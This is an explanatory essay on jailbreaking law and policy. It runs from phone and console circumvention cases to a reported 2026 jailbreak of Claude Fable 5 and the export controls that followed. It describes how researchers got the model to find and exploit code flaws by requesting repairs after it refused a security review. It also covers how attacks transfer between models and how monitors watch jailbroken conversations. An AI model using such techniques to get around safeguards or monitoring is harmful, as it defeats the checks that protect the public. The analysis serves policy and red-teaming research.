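The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for the phone exemption that the Librarian granted in July 2010. Apple opposed it, arguing in part that hackers could use a modified phone to crash cell towers. The Register found that jailbreaking a phone to run lawfully obtained apps was fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. A typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes of Apple's code out of more than 8 million. The Register also thought Apple was mainly protecting its control over which apps people ran, an interest copyright doesn't exist to protect.

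The table follows the main decisions since then.

| Year | Phones and tablets | Consoles | Research and other devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | phones granted | not at issue | |
| 2012 | phones renewed, tablets refused | refused | |
| 2015 | tablets granted | refused, except for preserving abandoned games | security research and smart TVs granted |
| 2018 | renewed | left out of a new repair exemption | voice assistants granted |
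| 2021 | renewed | repair of disc drives granted | routers granted |
| 2024 | renewed | wider game preservation refused | AI trustworthiness research refused |

Tablets did not get an exemption in 2012, mainly because the Register thought nobody had defined "tablet" well enough to exclude laptops and e-book readers. In 2015 supporters proposed a better definition, "portable all-purpose mobile computing devices", and got their exemption.

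The refusal to grant consoles an exemption had stronger grounds. Supporters of the exemption argued that console owners wanted to run Linux and homebrew, much as phone owners wanted unapproved apps. The Register answered that a console's locks protect the games as well as the console's own software, that jailbreaks had led to piracy, and that people who wanted Linux could run it on many other machines. Console makers could also point to the PlayStation 3, whose security had collapsed two years earlier.

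iPhone jailbreaks led to piracy too, so the distinction between phones and consoles is less clear than it sounds. But console makers depend on game sales, so piracy hurts them more directly than it hurt Apple. Still, few Wii owners used the Homebrew Channel, which suggests that few console owners would use an exemption. The console makers could reply that the ban helped to keep the number low, and no evidence settles the point.

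The concern about markets, first raised over earlier consoles, came up again in 2024, when libraries and archives asked to share out-of-print games with researchers remotely. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024) quotes a report that the Register sided with the Entertainment Software Association, which feared a free "online arcade" that would compete with re-releases of classic games.

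The law still allows console locks to be bypassed in two narrow cases. Owners may get past a lock to repair a disc drive, but must restore it afterwards. Libraries may jailbreak a console when necessary to preserve games whose online support has ended.

Since 2015 the law has also allowed researchers to circumvent locks to look for security flaws. They must act in good faith, take care to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to improve security. They must also work on a device they acquired lawfully or have permission from whoever owns or operates the system, a condition that matters a great deal for language models.

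### Sony and Nintendo go to court

Sony sued George Hotz and members of fail0verflow in January 2011, days after Hotz published the PlayStation 3's root key. It relied on section 1201 and on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The CFAA claim was odd because Hotz had bought the console he was accused of hacking. A judge ordered him to stop distributing his work while the case continued, and another judge let Sony seek the IP addresses of people who had visited his website.

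Sony and Hotz settled at the end of March, before any trial. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on hacking Sony's products, with damages of $10,000 for each breach, up to $250,000. Sony had stopped its best-known opponent in under three months, but the key remained public.

The hacker collective Anonymous also attacked Sony's websites that April in protest at the suit. Later that month, intruders stole data on some 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, and Sony kept the network offline for more than three weeks. The protest should fairly clearly count as a consequence of suing Hotz, but the theft shouldn't, because nobody has shown that it was revenge for the lawsuit.

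The US prosecuted Gary Bowser, a Canadian, for his work with Team Xecuter, which sold devices and software that let people play copied games on the Switch and other consoles. Police arrested him in the Dominican Republic in September 2020, and he pleaded guilty in the US the following year to conspiracy and to trafficking in circumvention devices. In February 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a separate civil case. He had made about $320,000 from the business over seven years, and when he left prison in 2023 he still owed nearly all of the money.

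Europe's leading case is, in principle, more favorable to toolmakers. Nintendo sued PC Box, an Italian company that sold devices for running unofficial software on the Wii and DS. PC Box argued that its customers wanted homebrew and that Nintendo was using its locks to block independent programs as well as pirated ones. In January 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law protects a lock built into a console, but only if the lock is proportionate. National courts must consider whether the vendor could have stopped piracy with less interference in lawful uses, and how people actually use the circumvention device.

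The case then returned to Milan, where the court applied this test in 2015 and still ruled for Nintendo. So a vendor in Europe may have to justify its lock, whereas section 1201 contains no such test. But someone who sells devices that bypass the lock will probably lose in either place if their customers mostly play copied games.

In 2019 Apple sued Corellium, a company that sells virtual iPhones that security researchers can jailbreak and study. A judge found in December 2020 that Corellium's copying of iOS was fair use, and an appeals court largely agreed in 2023. Apple had also argued that the product was an illegal circumvention tool, but the companies settled that claim in 2021 before any court decided it.

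### What the lawsuits changed

Legal action changed who supplied jailbreaks more than whether jailbreaks existed. A business like Team Xecuter needs a brand, a payment system and resellers, all of which investigators can trace, so prosecutors could do real damage when they took on the group. A hobbyist who gives away a file under a pseudonym is much harder to find and has little money to pay damages.

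Phone jailbreaking gained an exemption in 2010 and stayed legal, but interest in it faded after 2012. People kept jailbreaking consoles without an exemption, even with Bowser's sentence as a warning. If the law had been the main influence, the opposite should have happened. This rough comparison can't isolate the law's effect, because console owners had a stronger motive to jailbreak. But it suggests that the law had less influence than what owners wanted and how hard the device was to break.

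Litigation may have deterred honest researchers more than pirates. Researchers who work under their own names and have employers have more to lose, and they often can't afford to find out in court whether an exception applies. This effect is hard to measure because nobody counts the research that people decided not to do.

### The AI exemption that the Copyright Office refused

In the 2024 round, supporters asked for an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which included testing for bias and other harmful output as well as security flaws. The existing exemption for security research didn't clearly cover all of this work, because a chatbot that favours one group over another has no security flaw in the usual sense. That August, the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for security researchers, and two academics, Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre,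 met the Copyright Office and asked for protection "not limited to security or safety" (*Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024).

Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption. She reasoned, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. A developer could have closed a researcher's account even if section 1201 had never existed, and an exemption could not have forced the developer to reopen it.

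The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the government agency that advises on these decisions, disagreed and would have supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who stressed that the refusal was not a comment on whether the research was worthwhile. The Copyright Office suggested in its recommendation that Congress or other agencies might take up issues that the Office had no power to settle.

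HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* and Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* both welcomed the Copyright Office's clarification, in its refusal, that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. Their reading seems right. A phone jailbreaker gets past a lock on Apple's software, but somebody who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer only gets different output from the developer's copyrighted program, without gaining access to the program itself, which stays on the server. Both organisations did have an interest in presenting a defeat as a win, because HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes and had joined the request, and the Hacking Policy Council is part of the Center.

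The clarification is the Copyright Office's opinion and doesn't bind the courts. It applies only to common techniques used alone, so it wouldn't cover a researcher who also broke encryption or used a stolen password.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which has to go through the full procedure again. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists phone jailbreaking, security research and the narrow permission for game preservation among those up for renewal. If the Librarian agrees, the renewed exemptions will last until October 2030. The first comments on new and contested proposals are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies a month after that.

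In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) counts 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions, which the Copyright Office has grouped into ten classes. Two concern video games, and another would let owners jailbreak a smart TV to remove the software that identifies what they are watching. The medical exemption lost its automatic renewal eight weeks after an appeals court rejected the manufacturers' challenge to it.

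Section 1201 does matter to AI in the collection of training data, where a lock can control access to a copyrighted work. The Copyright Office confirmed in the October notice that an existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit universities bypass such locks to assemble training data, within limits.

### Stolen keys and broken terms

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. It accused them of stealing its customers' credentials for an AI service that runs OpenAI's models and selling access along with software that got around the safeguards. Buyers used the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued under the CFAA, section 1201 and the law against organised crime, among other laws.

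The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 the company said that members of the group had begun blaming one another, and it named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft would find it hard to collect a US judgment in most of those places.

This case looks more like Bowser's than like an ordinary model jailbreak, because the defendants allegedly ran a business, supplied a tool and used other people's accounts. The stolen credentials make the CFAA claim much easier, whatever the court thinks of the safeguards. So the suit doesn't conflict with the Copyright Office's view, and a win for Microsoft would be little evidence of how a court would treat someone who jailbreaks a model from their own account.

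That person is probably safe from the CFAA too, although the question isn't fully settled. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break that law merely by misusing information on a computer they are entitled to use. The jailbreak itself is mostly a breach of contract, though what they do with a dangerous answer can still be a crime.

Developers rarely need a court to act against users who get around a model's safeguards. Their usage policies forbid it, and they can close an account the same day. A ban costs almost nothing compared with a lawsuit, and it works even when the developer doesn't know the user's name or country. But it is a much weaker punishment, and the developer alone decides whether the user deserved it.

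The last point causes trouble for research because a study of how a model handles requests about weapons can, early on, look exactly like an attempt to build a weapon. A ban then ends the study, since the researcher doesn't have their own copy of the model to work on.

### Promises not to sue or ban

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two promises that developers could make to independent researchers. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal promise isn't enough without the technical one, because a suspension can stop a project as effectively as a lawsuit. They cite the image generator Midjourney, which suspended the artist Reid Southen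 while he was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted film images. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or at least give reasons for a suspension and hear appeals. Outside vetting would also keep developers from admitting only researchers likely to judge them favorably. But like vetted access to cyber models, it still leaves out people without an institution behind them.

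Developers and governments have adopted parts of this:

- The US Justice Department had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't clearly extend to research on bias or other harmful output, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes furthest. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise no legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as following the developer's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.
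- In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard statement with which a company can authorise good-faith AI research and promise not to sue over it. It protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.
- In July 2026 Latvia's defence ministry proposed a law that would let researchers probe essential services and critical infrastructure, as *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports. An AI developer would be covered only if it fell into one of those categories.

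The EU promise comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, since "technical retaliation" presumably includes closing an account. But the code limits that promise to evaluators whom the developer has agreed to give access. It may offer little protection to someone who accidentally finds a universal jailbreak while using an ordinary subscription. That person still depends on the developer's own reporting channel and is subject to any non-disclosure agreement it requires.

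### Whose property is it?

Most people who defended device jailbreaking argued that they could do what they liked with a device they had bought. The law never fully accepted this. Apple argued in the 2010 proceeding that it only licensed the iPhone's software, and the Register relied on fair use instead of deciding who owned the copy on each phone. Still, ownership made the restriction seem unreasonable to the public and gave owners a concrete loss to point to. The buyers who sued Sony for removing Linux support from the PlayStation 3, for example, got a $3.75 million settlement in 2018, eight years after the update.

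The user of a hosted model has bought access to a service, on terms that the developer can usually change. If the developer withdraws something it advertised, a subscriber may have a consumer claim much like that of the PlayStation owners. But the claim would be for a refund, not for a right to bypass the safeguards. The security research exemption would not help either, even if section 1201 applied, because the computer belongs to the developer or its cloud provider and the researcher does not have the required permission.

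The case for letting people test hosted models therefore has to rest on other people's interests. The public benefits when outsiders find a dangerous weakness before a criminal does, and developers have reasons to understate such weaknesses. This is a good argument, arguably better than the one the hobbyists had, but it supports a narrower freedom. A researcher who relies on it has to show that the work serves the public, whereas an iPhone owner never had to explain why they wanted a different home screen. The researcher also can't object much to conditions on how they handle a harmful answer.

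Those outside interests also limit the developer. Apple's warning about attacks on phone towers had little influence in 2010, partly because copyright law was the wrong place to raise it. No such attack became known, although millions of people jailbroke their phones. AI developers have much better evidence for their similar claims about weapons and cyberattacks, because the AI Security Institute has measured what models can do with their safeguards off. But if the danger is real, a government may not want to rely on terms of use, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls instead.

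## Why did one jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and switched it off for every user that Friday. In between, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The government responded with export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It had never before used them to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity.

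### From release to suspension

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. The public version, Fable 5, had much stronger safeguards. A jailbreak that defeated all of them would have given anyone roughly the capabilities of Mythos 5.

On release day, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. His team had got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) at first connected the government's order with this work, but Anthropic's later timeline confirms that the order followed Amazon's report.

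Amazon's finding was narrower. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could in principle use repair requests to look for weaknesses. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

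Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SiliconANGLE cites. The White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he declined.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

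US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign residents of the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order allowed to keep using the model. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight.

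Regulating by nationality was odd if the problem was a jailbreak, because American criminals can use one as well as foreign criminals. But the Commerce Department already had the power to do this and could use it at once. Its "is-informed" letters privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and the department has often used them to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. It also suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, the department may have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies.

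### The government's reasons

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He considered this serious, especially since Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

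*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, makes a more careful version of this argument. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the public version might pose the kind of foreseeable risk that would lead a government to intervene if it came from another technology. This is a good argument for governments being able to intervene, but it justifies this order only if Amazon's technique reached the dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic denies.

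Amazon's involvement makes the warning more credible. The company has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it had good reason not to raise a false alarm. It could still have overstated the danger in good faith.

The jailbreak may not have been the only concern. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. If Semafor is right, this would explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, whose users have much less need for a jailbreak, and why he chose a law about foreigners. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) also describes official concern about military intelligence services in China and Russia.

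Some observers suspected retaliation instead. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report, based on one anonymous source, that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer may have contributed to the order because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". The government could have reduced the suspicion by publishing the order and its reasons, but it published neither.

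### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but argued that attackers could get the same results from other models. It tested weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and many of them found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the order kept very little from a foreign attacker, who could have used Kimi instead.

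Moussouris went further and denied that the behaviour was a bypass. Defenders need a model to repair code, explain the repair and write tests that confirm it works, and she called this the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

She is right about what defenders need, and Anthropic's own rules classify fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign. But Fable 5 had refused to review the code, and the researchers got similar information by asking it for something else. That seems enough to call the technique a jailbreak, though a minor one.

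The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. Its first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), described only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. The demonstration appeared in the fuller account on 30 June. There may be an innocent explanation, because a test of whether a patch works can look much like an exploit.

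Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also doesn't show whether the technique could get Fable 5 to find flaws that other models miss, which would be the model's special danger. The researchers had used known or planted flaws, which many models can find. Ruling out that danger would require trying the technique on much harder code. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published results cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic's other safeguards might well have stopped a more ambitious attempt.

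Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic disagrees, describing Mythos 5 as better at such work than any other model. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the signatures are better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what the technique could do.

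### The fix and the return

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its release depended on its safeguards.

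Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach people who shouldn't have it (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The block rate is evidence against the first part of her prediction, at least for this technique, but the false positives support the second.

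The fix probably didn't take much away from attackers. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. The classifier mainly helped Anthropic satisfy the government without withdrawing the model for good.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's experts thought much more highly of the original safeguards than the order implied. Outsiders can't easily check this, because administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

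Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful future models and their safeguards, and to notify it when somebody finds a significant jailbreak. It offered staff and computing power for government testing as well. DW reports that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks as one reason for lifting the restrictions. The government may have cared more about these promises than about the classifier.

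The process drew criticism too. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released a letter dated 18 June warning Lutnick that this new use of export controls raised important questions for the whole US AI industry. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers the controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

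### Placing the finding on a severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

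The last column of the table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. These are estimates based on the public accounts, not official scores.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | probably zero, if weaker models match the results |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | fairly low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
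| Ease of weaponisation | How much work and skill with language models does an attack take? | moderate: a simple request, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | high: easy to stumble on, and public soon after the order |

Under the draft, a finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. The rule is sensible, because an easy, well-known trick that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But it makes the rating depend on a single judgement, which in this case was the one in dispute. If an assessor had given Amazon's finding even one point for capability gain, the other criteria would have counted, and the technique's simplicity would have raised the total.

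The order also made the technique easier to discover. Amazon's report was confidential, but by the following Monday the method was in a Fortune headline.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would get a high rating. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A score is therefore valid only for a particular date, and a jailbreak can become less severe without anybody fixing it.

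Capability gain depends partly on what other public models will do, so a jailbreak of a well-defended model scores lower when its competitors are easy to jailbreak. In the July tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 was far easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. An assessor could fairly say that a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little if Grok already gives the same help. But if every developer reasons this way, they can all use one company's weak safeguards to excuse their own.

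Under the draft, assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak relies on a fundamental capability that the developer can't block soon. Moussouris made a similar point about Amazon's technique, but saw it as a reason to leave the behaviour alone. The draft treats the lack of a fix as an added danger, but sometimes there is no fix because the behaviour is too useful to remove.

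In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes its ratings for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

In June, CNAS had suggested another useful criterion, which it calls depth. Depth is whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer, or throughout a long conversation or a task the model carries out by itself. This would help describe the AI Security Institute's work on Fable 5, which began with single answers and later reached tasks with several steps.

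### What a score can't settle

The security industry has used CVSS for nearly two decades, with mixed results. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that a CVSS score describes a flaw without showing whether attackers are using it or what the affected system does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on these scores. Jailbreak scores will have the same limitation, because a technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot.

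Somebody also has to assign the score. Developers have an interest in low scores for their own models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that developers already dispute the severity of reports. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. This would have helped a lot in June, when the public had to rely mostly on Anthropic for the comparison with other models. But government testers could face political pressure, especially when the administration is already in a dispute with the developer.

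Even an undisputed score wouldn't determine when a government should take a model offline. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but that commitment doesn't cover withdrawing the model. CNAS lists stronger responses, escalating from broad safeguard changes to identity checks to cutting off public access. It recommends matching the response to the risk, but doesn't say what level of risk would justify each step.

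Withdrawing a model after every jailbreak can't be the rule. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof supports Anthropic's complaint that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing new models. But it doesn't excuse weak safeguards, because it doesn't show that dangerous jailbreaks have to be easy to find.

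A shared scale for jailbreak severity might have slowed the June order by giving officials specific claims to check. It would not have settled a suspicion that a Chinese group had access to Mythos, because such a scale doesn't measure who has the model.

### Why jailbroken phones stayed on sale

In the phone and console cases, courts and prosecutors acted against people who supplied the tools, such as Gary Bowser and George Hotz. The products stayed on sale, even when no update could fix the flaw. Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 when checkm8 appeared, and Sony kept selling the PlayStation 3 after Hotz published its root key.

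The authorities had much less reason to withdraw a phone or console. Piracy on a jailbroken console costs companies money, and a jailbroken phone mostly puts its owner at risk. The Copyright Office recommended the phone exemption in 2010 despite Apple's warning about attacks on cell towers. Ending sales also wouldn't have affected the millions of vulnerable devices that people already owned, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everybody the same evening. That makes withdrawal a more effective remedy for a hosted model than for a phone, but it also lets a government act more easily before it has good evidence.

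Export controls on security technology are a closer precedent. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption. The cryptographer Adam Back protested in 1995 by printing three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, which was supposedly illegal to take abroad. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the rules, writes that their wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Defenders needed years of talks to win exemptions, while the approved users of Mythos 5 got theirs in two weeks.

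Those rules restricted encryption and intrusion software because of what they could do, whether or not anybody had broken a lock. By contrast, the US government let Anthropic sell Fable 5 to the public while its safeguards seemed to hold. It restricted the model as a sensitive technology only after Amazon reported a way past them. A developer can now lose the right to sell a product because of a jailbreak, a risk that Apple and Sony never seem to have faced with their devices.

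## What difference does it make who holds the restricted system?

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in an evening because every copy ran on servers it controlled or rented. Apple and Sony can't do the same because the buyer takes the phone or console home. A hosted model is therefore easier to defend than a device in several ways, though not all. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all that advantage.

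### What the developer gains by keeping the model

The maker of a device has to get each fix onto machines that other people own. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. Sony's fix for the Relapse jailbreak, for example, had not reached most consoles in shops. A hosted model has no patch gap, because a fix applies to every user as soon as the developer installs it.

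Users of a hosted model also have no old version to stay on. Apple's refusal to sign old versions of iOS stops owners from going back to one, but they can usually keep the version they have. Honest customers of a hosted model lose that option too, which matters to a company that has built a product around one version. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once people are using it.

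Device hackers can work in private for years, whereas every attempt on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says this changed his mind. He had worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade and believed for most of that time that the problem was unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, and Gleave finds it very hard to stop a jailbroken model from mentioning the harmful plan in its written reasoning.

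His argument works only if the developer runs the monitors. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, but Gleave estimates that the best hosted models take a determined expert weeks. AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol much faster, though AISI could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

Keeping records doesn't help if nobody checks them in time. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's model before OpenAI did.

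Users can also get around account bans. Anthropic has stopped people in China from opening Claude accounts, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers supply them. He would require a minimum deposit instead of an identity check. Users would then lose money each time they were banned, somewhat as a banned PlayStation owner loses the console's online features. A deposit would also deter some honest users with little money, so its size would matter.

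### What it doesn't gain

A developer that controls the servers still lacks an exact rule to enforce. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system classified the question as biology and passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic can tolerate such mistakes in biology because a wide safety margin there affects relatively few paying customers. It can't be as cautious about code, because malicious system software resembles the legitimate kind and AI developers earn much of their money from programming. Chemistry is hard because international conventions already name the chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive part is how to make them, and that overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

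A fast repair can therefore still have serious drawbacks, as Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 did. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), published by a company that sells security products, gives another example from academic research on a technique that gets models to make bad moral judgements. Only one of the filters it lists held up, letting 16.6% of attacks through, and it did so by marking 69.3% of the samples as needing caution. Such a filter would probably also flag many ordinary questions about right and wrong.

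The same technique worked on models from five developers. Its success rate ranged from 44.8% on a small Llama model from Meta to 91.1% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba in between. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, and the researchers think this is because they follow instructions better. These were mostly older models, and a bad moral judgement is much less dangerous than help with a weapon. Device exploits rarely transfer between manufacturers in this way. The checkm8 exploit depended on a mistake in particular Apple chips, so it was useless against a PlayStation. Language models from different companies probably share weaknesses because they learn from similar text to do much the same job.

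An attack developed on one model doesn't always work on another, though. Gleave says one older method, developing an attack on a model with public parameters and then trying it on a hosted one, has become less effective as companies' training methods have diverged. In FAR.AI's tests, none of the attacks that were universal against Grok 4.5 was universal against Fable 5.

An attacker can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", which is somewhat exaggerated because the weakest model may also be less capable. Console makers don't have the problem of attackers switching to a weaker system, because a jailbroken Wii can't run copied PlayStation 5 games.

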